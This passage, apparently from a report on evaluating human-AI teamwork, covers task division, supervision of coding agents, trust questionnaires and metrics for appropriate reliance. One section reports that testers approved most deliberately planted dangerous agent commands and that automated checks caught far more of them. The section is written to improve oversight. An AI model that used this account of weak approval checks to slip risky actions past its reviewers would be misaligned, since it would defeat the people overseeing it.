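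A buyer should test a fault in the process while the AI is working separately from a fault in the AI itself. If people must be able to take over when the system fails, it is safer to keep them involved in deciding what to do.

### Handing over by confidence

A fixed division gives the same steps to the same partner in every case. Staff can learn it quickly and it's clear who is responsible, but it treats easy and hard cases alike. Alternatively, the AI can handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person.

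Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. It keeps 800 cases, of which it gets 780 right, and passes the other 200 to a person. The AI would have got 120 of those 200 right. If the person gets 150 right, the team's total is 930. If the person gets only 110 right, the total is 890, and the AI would have done better alone. The benefit of dividing the work depends on the person's accuracy on the cases the AI passes on, which may be harder than average for people too, so an evaluator who tests the person on a random sample will probably overestimate it.

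The method also fails if the AI is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, as Xu and colleagues found in their experiment. Before adopting the method, an organisation should use its own cases to check how accurate the AI is above and below the proposed cut-off.

Language-model agents can hand over more loosely, by stopping to ask a question. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This suggests that the agent can recognize to some extent when it needs help, but Anthropic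 acknowledges that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Shifting tasks with workload

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and system during the work. For example, a system might take over routine radio messages when an air traffic controller is busy and return them when traffic eases. In adaptable automation, the controller decides when to switch.

*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of both kinds. Adaptive automation improved task performance (g of about 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety measures such as handling failures (0.30, 0.05 to 0.55). It also reduced workload (0.50, 0.25 to 0.75). These are small to medium effects, and only about half the studies found better performance.

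The averages probably overstate what adaptation contributes. Some studies compared adaptive automation with a fixed level of automation and others with fully manual work, so part of the benefit may come from automation rather than adaptation. The figures are also rounded and come from a conference paper by a single author. A buyer choosing between fixed and adaptive products needs a test in which both can do the same tasks and only the switching differs.

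The gains from switching seem to depend on what triggers the switch. Johnson found the largest gains when systems responded to the operator's state, such as signs of high workload, and smaller gains when they responded to events, such as an alarm. Systems that responded to a drop in performance had the smallest and least consistent gains. In experiments by Sauer and others that Johnson cites, switching based on performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. An operator who makes a small mistake may expect to recover from it and resent losing control. Some newer systems therefore switch only when performance drops and workload is also high.

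When the division of work adapts, the person and the machine may each expect the other to act, a risk that a fixed division does not create. Adaptation makes most sense when demands vary a lot and the system can show clearly who is in control. For steady work, Johnson's results suggest that a well-designed fixed division may do almost as well.

### When people choose what to delegate

People can also decide for themselves when to let an AI act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance to answer. Before each question, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, without knowing what it would have answered.

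Over 387 of these decisions, eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it active. They achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew all the questions and the AI's behaviour in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted the AI too often and lost the benefit of its correct answers.

Their timing was much worse, with only 9% of mutings coming at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points for the team, and the other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. So people can gain from controlling an AI even when they time their decisions badly. The size of the gain is an estimate, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered a question that the AI got wrong first.

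Teams muted the AI agents more often on topics where the agents were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. But muting an agent because of one topic also silenced it on every later topic. Gor and colleagues recommend letting people delegate by topic or difficulty.

The AI agents' own confidence would not have solved the problem. In another part of the tournament, teams saw the AI's answers before deciding. When the people and the AI disagreed, choosing between them by confidence was about as accurate as guessing. The agents came from different developers, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

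### Supervising several agents

Software developers now often run several AI agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers who regularly do this. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions. All 14 worked in the same research organisation, so these numbers may be high for less practised users.

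One person can supervise only a few agents at once. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, its full cycle lasts 25 minutes, so one person can supervise at most five agents. If the person also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the cycle lasts 27 minutes and takes seven minutes of the person's time, which lowers the limit to three. Even then, some agents will have to wait, because they rarely need help at evenly spaced times.

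One person cannot keep up with reading everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about five. At those rates, even a single agent writes at least six times as fast as its supervisor can read.

Better tools help people keep up with AI agents but do not necessarily give them more control. Long and colleagues built a system that shows how tasks depend on one another, keeps a record of each session and indicates which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the system, they completed work 63% faster, supervised one more agent at their peak and spent less effort on tracking. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, which an organisation could easily miss if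 it counted only completed tasks.

### When approval stops being a check

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they refuse dangerous commands more often than safe ones.

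Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is close to the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse commands of any kind. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but approval this indiscriminate hardly works as a check.

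An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic has since made automated checking the default for most subscribers to Claude Code. The company was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because the code was not theirs. The experiment did not measure how often the automated check blocks safe commands. Even so, the difference is large enough that designers should not count routine human approval as a strong safeguard.

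People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of these rejections may be about taste or a change of mind, but people can at least judge a plan using their own knowledge of the goal. It therefore makes sense to ask them to approve the plan and the few actions that would be hard to undo, and to let an automated check handle the rest.

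If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. This returns control to the person when something unusual is happening, but it also gives the most doubtful cases to a reviewer who may have stopped paying attention. The request should make clear that it differs from the routine ones.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, and people who had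 bad experiences may have stopped using the product.

Some users supervise an agent more closely when its mistakes would harm someone else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them only when needed. When the agent reviews a colleague's code, the engineer goes back to checking each review by hand.

### Leaving one partner out

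A person should stay out of a step when the AI does it better alone, the person has no useful information that the AI lacks, and someone or something else can catch a serious failure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the second condition. People may treat an AI's answer as new evidence when it comes from facts they have already considered. For example, if a nurse and an AI have read the same notes, their agreement adds little evidence, but the nurse may become much more certain.

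In this model, if the two partners' information overlaps heavily, the AI should work alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. With less overlap, it has to be considerably more capable. Training or a display that separates new information from old would raise that threshold further. The model assumes a particular kind of human error, so it can guide testing, but testing is still necessary.

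A person should not be the last safeguard when they have no time to respond. They can contribute more by setting limits beforehand, such as which records an agent may change, and by checking a sample of its work afterwards.

A person should do a step by hand when checking and correcting the AI's work would take just as long. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to write a letter, six to check an AI draft, and another ten to rewrite a bad draft. If 30% of drafts are bad, using the AI takes nine minutes per letter on average, which saves one minute. If 40% are bad, the average rises to ten minutes and the AI saves no time.

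Teams should also not give the AI any step where nobody could notice a serious failure in time, even if the AI performs well on average. In the hospital example, the AI can safely search the records only if the ward keeps its own discharge list. Without that list, staff might not learn that the AI missed a patient until the patient returned to hospital.

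## Measuring trust

A good division of work helps only if people follow the AI on the steps it does well and check it on the others. Trust influences whether they do. Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

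### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide whether to trust a system. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A radiologist might trust a screening AI because it has found cancers for a year, because its developer trained it on similar images, or because it is meant for routine screening.

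Trust that has only one of these bases tends to be fragile. A radiologist who knows only the AI's track record can't interpret a surprising miss. One who also knows that the AI performs poorly on images with breast implants can attribute a miss on such an image to the implant and keep trusting the AI on other images.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) group trust by its source, as Patton explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risks of the task or the person's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system.

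People who are inclined to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 19% for people who scored low. This is one condition of one experiment, but it is a reason not to use such questionnaires to choose who supervises an AI.

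A failure should usually change learned trust more than a success does. Suppose a new user thinks a system is equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate. One correct answer should raise the user's estimate of the chance that it is 95% accurate from 50% to 58%. One wrong answer should instead lower that estimate to 14%, because a 70% accurate system makes errors six times as often as a 95% accurate one. The user would then need about six correct answers in a row to return to 50%. A sharp fall in trust after an early failure can therefore be sensible.

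In studies that Lee and See review, some people's trust changed substantially as the automation became more or less capable, while others' changed little. Some errors take much longer than others to affect trust. A radiologist sees a false mark at once but may learn of a missed cancer only years later, if at all.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do on each kind of case, not just on average. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of images of ordinary breast tissue and 75% of images of dense tissue, and a clinic sees equal numbers of both. A radiologist who thinks the AI is right 85% of the time on every image has the average right but trusts the AI too little on ordinary tissue and too much on dense tissue. A colleague who estimates 92% for ordinary tissue and 78% for dense tissue has the same average but a much better idea of when to check the AI's answer.

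Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Trust can also be specific to one function of a system or to the current situation. Someone can trust an AI agent to search records without trusting its summaries of them, and may need to trust it less after an update.

An evaluator can measure calibration by asking people how often they think the AI is right on each kind of case, then comparing their answers with its actual accuracy. Patton reports that users often underestimate how reliable automation is. A questionnaire score can't replace these estimates because a trust score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, warns that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

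Calibrating trust only makes sense when the AI's answer can be compared with a right one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the example of a hiker choosing between two paths as a storm approaches. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for choosing a path. Similarly, a hospital can check an AI's cancer readings against later diagnoses, but it has no such record to show whether a frail patient should choose treatment.

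### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five negative statements describe the system as deceptive, underhanded or harmful, or the person as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven describe the system as dependable, reliable, having integrity or providing security, or the person as confident in it, familiar with it or able to trust it.

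Jian and colleagues' trust scale became popular before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) rated its original development at 46%. Jian and colleagues did not define trust or report testing the scale's reliability or validity. They also tested single words, but the published scale uses full statements.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing tests. In each of its two studies, 270 participants read a short description of an AI they had supposedly used before. One described an assistant that recommends phone plans. In the good version, the recommended plan had suited them, while in the bad version it had poor reception and too little data, and they were stuck with it for six months. The second study varied the AI's integrity instead,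 for example by changing whether the assistant listed sponsored plans first without telling the user.

Trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, depending on the product. People's answers to the different items were also consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the answers agree more closely.

Answering 12 questions interrupts people's work, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short form from the three statements that performed best. For the phone-plan assistant, these were "I can trust the AI assistant", "The AI assistant is reliable" and "I am confident in the AI assistant". The score is the average of the three ratings. In two further studies, 182 and 180 participants rated the assistant on either the full scale or the short form.

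| What differed between versions | Scale | Average, bad version | Average, good version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form responded at least as strongly as the full scale, even to integrity, which none of its items mentions. Its alpha was 0.97, but part of that comes from repetition. If k items vary equally and have an average correlation of r with one another,

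alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three items, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so people were giving almost the same answer three times. With 12 items, an alpha of 0.94 requires an average correlation of only about 0.57. The short form is therefore useful for quickly detecting a drop in trust, but it is poor at identifying the cause.

Participants in vignette studies read about an AI without working with it and had nothing to lose. The good and bad versions also differed far more than two versions of a real product usually would. The results show that the scale can separate a good system from an obviously bad one, but not that it would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%.

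McGrath and colleagues also measured people's intentions rather than their behavior. Trust scores, together with factors such as age and which version people had read, explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. But people who have just said they trust an assistant will probably also say they would follow its recommendation.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original scale is also skewed towards positive ratings. Evaluators should therefore compare scores between systems or over time and not treat every score above the midpoint of 4 as a sign of trust.

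### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Analysts who agree with them reverse the five negative ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 ratings. Others think distrust is a separate attitude, and that a person can have a lot of both trust and distrust, or little of either.

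Scharowski and colleagues measured trust and distrust in a study of 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that the sky was brown, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.6 when it worked and 2.0 when it failed, while average distrust was 2.3 and 4.8, respectively.

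The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, clearly weaker than in the original study. A model that treated trust and distrust as two factors also fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, although it missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Even −0.70 probably overstates the connection, because a failing AI both lowers trust and raises distrust. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

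The wording of the scale could explain part of this result. People sometimes misread negative statements, and some give high ratings to almost everything. Both weaken the correlation between positive and negative items, even if the items measure a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues point out that trust and distrust also correlated differently with emotion. Positive feelings, for example, correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. A habit of giving high ratings could also produce that pattern, so the dispute remains open.

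Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. This takes no extra effort, and a combined score can hide important differences. Suppose a newcomer with no firm opinion averages 2 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items. An experienced user who trusts a chatbot to draft letters but always checks its references averages 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. After the negative items are reversed, both get a combined score of 3.7. The newcomer needs experience with the system, while the experienced user may already be using it well.

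### Other scales and altered wording

Two trust questionnaires may measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and others published in 2017, and found that the two were only weakly related. Two studies that used different scales and reached opposite conclusions about trust may therefore not contradict each other. The Chancey scale has separate factors for performance, process and purpose, so it may be more useful for finding out why trust changed.

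Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-item scale for systems that hold conversations. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to find the scale's structure and another 1,426 to confirm it. The scale has four parts:

| Part | Items | Example of what it covers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | Seeing the AI as a close friend | 0.94 |
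| Perceived risk | 5 | Finding the AI deceptive | 0.89 |
| Competence trust | 6 | Finding the AI reliable | 0.86 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | Expecting the AI to keep a confidence | 0.81 |

Scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people reported using generative AI. But Sun and colleagues did not vary how trustworthy the AI was, so their surveys can't show whether scores would fall if a system got worse. The scale suits research on chatbots that people talk to about personal matters. It is less suited to evaluating a hospital's diagnostic tool, because there is little reason to ask radiologists whether they consider the tool a friend.

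Researchers also often reword existing scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, usually without testing the new version. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" is a small change, and both they and McGrath and colleagues tested scales worded this way. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) made a larger change, replacing "system" with "explanation" in ten items, including one about the negative consequences of the explanation's actions. An explanation doesn't act, and a person can find an explanation clear while distrusting the AI behind it, so scores from such a version are not comparable with scores from the original.

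### Why trust is a poor guide to what people do

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence, or reliance, on it. People who trusted a system more did not depend on it much more.

Patton's dissertation reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton counted 14 articles, but the table of results contains 25 correlations from only 10. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If both measures follow bell curves, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people is also the more dependent one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and dependence were unrelated.

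Some studies were tiny, and the 0.71 came from six people. The wide range also suggests the connection is stronger in some settings than in others. But the average is too low for trust scores and observations of what people do to substitute for each other.

Workload, lack of time to switch a system on, and self-confidence can all make people's reliance on a system differ from their trust in it. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. An expert and a novice who trust an AI equally may therefore rely on it very differently.

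Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that changed the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. When an organisation improves its AI and trust rises, staff may not have changed how they work to the same degree.

Trust scores are still useful for other purposes. They can help predict whether people will choose to use a system, although much of the evidence relies on self-reported intentions and use. They can also show whether staff accept a system they have to use. Patton argues that people who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which takes attention away from their other work. Repeated scores from the same people can reveal changes worth investigating, such as a fall in trust after an update.

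### Signs of trust in behaviour and the body

Some researchers infer trust from where people look, since a person who trusts a system may check it less. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, but it comes from just three correlations in two papers, one of which had six participants. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*. People who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often, but trust in its process or purpose showed no such link.

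People also look away from an automated task for reasons unrelated to trust. In a 2018 study that Patton reviews, participants looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. Anyone judging by gaze alone would have concluded that trust had risen.

Researchers also record heart rate variability, skin conductance and brain activity. These can change with stress or effort, so on their own they can't show that a person's trust has changed. They may be worth adding to a laboratory study but aren't necessary in an ordinary workplace trial.

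### A schedule for a trial

No study has established the best times to measure trust. For a three-month trial, the following schedule is a reasonable starting point.

| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| After training, before real use | All 12 items, the AI's estimated accuracy on each main kind of case, and people's confidence in their own work on the same cases |
| At the end of each shift for two weeks, then weekly | The three-item short form |
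| Every four weeks | Estimated accuracy and self-confidence again |
| After a serious failure or a model update | The short form on the same day and a week later, with new accuracy estimates |
| At the end | All 12 items, estimated accuracy, self-confidence, and whether people want to keep the system and why |

The full scale includes the three short-form statements, so an evaluator can calculate the short score each time trust is measured and track it through the whole trial. The wording has to stay the same throughout. People should answer during a break, because questions in the middle of a task may change how they use the AI. Managers should not see individual answers, or staff may report the trust they think their employer wants.

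A small trial can detect only large changes. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, an evaluator needs about 92 people in each of two groups to have about an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between them. If the evaluator instead measures the same people twice, and their two scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 30 people are enough. When only a dozen radiologists take part, the evaluator should treat a small shift in their average score as a reason to talk to them, not as a finding.

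The evaluator should also record the AI's actual accuracy and what people did with its advice over the same period. If accuracy on dense tissue falls after an update but the radiologists' estimates of it stay the same, they need to know about the change, even if they are satisfied with the system. If their estimates are correct but they still accept the AI's wrong answers, workload or the display's design is a more likely cause than too much trust.

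## Measuring whether people follow the AI at the right moments

Trust scores only weakly predict what people do, so an evaluator also has to record how people respond to the AI's advice. Counting how often they agree with it is not enough, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer without it.

### Answering once or twice

In the two-step protocol, a person answers a case, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. In the one-step protocol, the person sees the advice from the start and answers once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used two or more steps and four used one, so some used both.

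The two-step protocol records the person's answer before they see the advice, so the evaluator can tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. But it takes longer, and answering first may change how people treat the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found signs of this when they re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and others, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction followed it at closer to the ideal rate than participants who saw it immediately, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. A two-step test may therefore make reliance look better than it will be with a product that shows its advice immediately.

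The one-step protocol is closer to how people use such a product. It shows how accurate the team is and how often people follow right and wrong advice, but not what each person would have answered alone. A separate group working without the AI can supply only an average, not these individual answers. A reasonable compromise is to use one step for most cases and two steps for a random sample.

### Why simple rates mislead

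Suppose people judge 200 yes-or-no cases with the two-step protocol. Their first answer and the AI's advice are both right in 120 cases and both wrong in 20. Only the AI is right in 40 cases, and only the person's first answer is right in the other 20. Nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with. People switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 cases where only the AI is right, and they keep their own answer in 11 of the 20 where only they are right.

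The final answer is right in 120 + 24 + 11 = 155 cases, or 77.5%. People alone were right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, so the team shows augmentation but not synergy.

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 173 of 200, or 86.5%. In 140 of those cases, the person and the AI agreed from the start. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, here 33 of 60, or 55%. Neither rate depends on whether people switched in the right cases. The team would have got 173 cases right if all 33 switches had been to correct advice, but only 133 if 20 of them had been to wrong advice.

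Final accuracy measures the result but not how people reached it. A team could also get 155 cases right by switching to the AI's answer in 16 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right and keeping the person's answer in 19 of the 20 where only the person was right. It could get the same score by switching in 34 of the 40 and keeping the person's answer in just 1 of the 20. The first team often rejects the AI's answer when it is right, while the second almost always accepts it when it is wrong, so they need opposite kinds of help.

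Researchers still often use accuracy for this purpose. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, measured appropriate reliance mainly by whether the final decision was correct. The researchers acknowledged that this is the same as team performance in a yes-or-no task, so they also separately counted how often people followed right advice, overrode wrong advice, followed wrong advice and overrode right advice.

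### Three ways to score the same answers

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways of scoring them. The last column gives the number of cases of each kind in the example.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
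| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
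| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 120 |

The traditional view ignores the first answer, so it also works with the one-step protocol. The simplest rates are

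over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 29 / 40 = 72.5%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 16 / 160 = 10%

In 20 of the 29 cases of over-reliance, people had already made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its advice, so the advice didn't mislead them, even though they failed to catch the error.

The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix avoid this problem by looking at disagreements:

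over-reliance = right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice / all disagreements = 9 / 60 = 15%

under-reliance = wrong final answers despite right advice / all disagreements = 16 / 60 = 27%

Over-reliance looks like much the bigger problem with the first pair of formulas, and under-reliance does with the second, although people behaved in exactly the same way. A claim that a product "reduces over-reliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

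The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It covers only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and gives two figures:

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right = 24 / 40 = 0.60

RSR = right first answers kept / cases where only the person was right = 11 / 20 = 0.55

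(In the review's appendix, a misprint gives the RSR formula the same numerator and denominator, so the result would always be 1.)

RAIR and RSR are only informative together. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0. People who can't tell right advice from wrong switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, so their RAIR and RSR add up to 1. In the example, people switched to 60% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice, which gives a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.55. These add up to 1.15, only slightly better than the total for people who can't tell the difference.

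So few cases count towards RSR that it is also hard to measure precisely. With 11 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.74, even if the cases are all independent. A more accurate AI leaves even fewer such cases. An evaluator could add extra cases that the AI gets wrong, but then people might learn to trust it less than they should in normal use.

Cabitza and others proposed the dominance view, which assesses whether the AI's influence improves or worsens the final decision. It covers all eight combinations and, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), measures the AI's influence with odds ratios instead of proportions. Its labels are easy to misread. For example, switching from a wrong answer to right advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", even though advice is meant to prompt such switches.

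When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

(The review's appendix swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction.) If someone values a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £240,000 and settles on £210,000, the weight is 0.25. The weight measures how far the person moved towards the advice, but not whether they were right to move.

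### What it takes to beat the AI

RAIR and RSR together determine whether the team does better than the AI alone. In the example, the number of right final answers is

120 + 40 × RAIR + 20 × RSR

The AI alone gets 120 + 40 right. The team therefore beats it only if

20 × RSR > 40 × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the number of AI errors that people avoid by keeping their own answer, and the right side is the number of correct suggestions they don't adopt. With a RAIR of 0.60, the right side is 16, so RSR must exceed 0.80. People would have to keep their own answer in at least 17 of the 20 cases, but they did so in only 11.

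They could also improve by switching more often when the AI is right. With a RAIR of 0.75, an RSR just above 0.50 would be enough. With a RAIR of 0.50 or less, no RSR would be high enough, because people would reject at least 20 correct suggestions and avoid at most 20 errors.

For other systems, the evaluator replaces 20 and 40 with the number of cases in which only the person or only the AI was right. These numbers matter as much as the two ratios, so the average of RAIR and RSR is a poor summary. It weights them equally even when one applies to twice as many cases.

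### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. In the example, the team did worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed the AI more. But by the traditional measure, they accepted 72.5% of its wrong advice and rejected only 10% of its right advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

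The definition also relies on hindsight. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases of a certain kind, and a doctor who is less reliable on them follows its advice. That choice is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong, but RSR counts it as a failure if the doctor's first answer was right. Because the definition counts only right and wrong choices, it also treats a wrong choice between two equally good sources the same as a clear mistake.

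Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. They define reliance as the chance of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ. Their measure uses four scores, shown here for the example:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Always using the better partner | 80% |
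| Choosing perfectly between the two answers | 90% |
| Choosing as well as possible while following the AI in 55% of disagreements | 86.5% |
| What people achieved | 77.5% |

The third score separates two kinds of loss. People followed the AI in 33 of 60 disagreements. If they had followed it in 33 cases where it was right, they would have scored 86.5%. The 3.5 points between that and 90% are the loss from relying on the AI at the wrong rate. The other 9 points, between 86.5% and 77.5%, are the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

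To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the difference between the first two scores, which is 10 points here. This gives a reliance loss of 0.35 and a discrimination loss of 0.90. Both losses are measured in payoff, so an evaluator can give a missed cancer more weight than an unnecessary recall.

In the example, people followed the AI slightly too rarely, since an ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 40 of the 60 disagreements. But telling them to trust it more would help little, because even following it every time would raise their score by only 2.5 points. They would gain more from learning which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

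Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and others on law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's answers. The participants therefore had almost no chance of showing synergy.

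The method's weak point is its 90% score for perfect choice, which assumes that someone could always tell who was right. If nothing in a case gave any clue, the best policy would be to always follow the AI, which would score 80%. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had held back. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a related point about software that assigns each case to a person or an AI. The software has to identify in fine detail where each is better, which becomes impossible when the person uses information the software doesn't have.

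The method also requires the person's own first answer and a choice between two options, so it doesn't cover estimates that fall between the person's and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Still, separating the two losses is more useful to a designer than a single rate of over-reliance, because it indicates whether to change how much people use the AI or how well they can judge its answers.

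### Could participants have known better?

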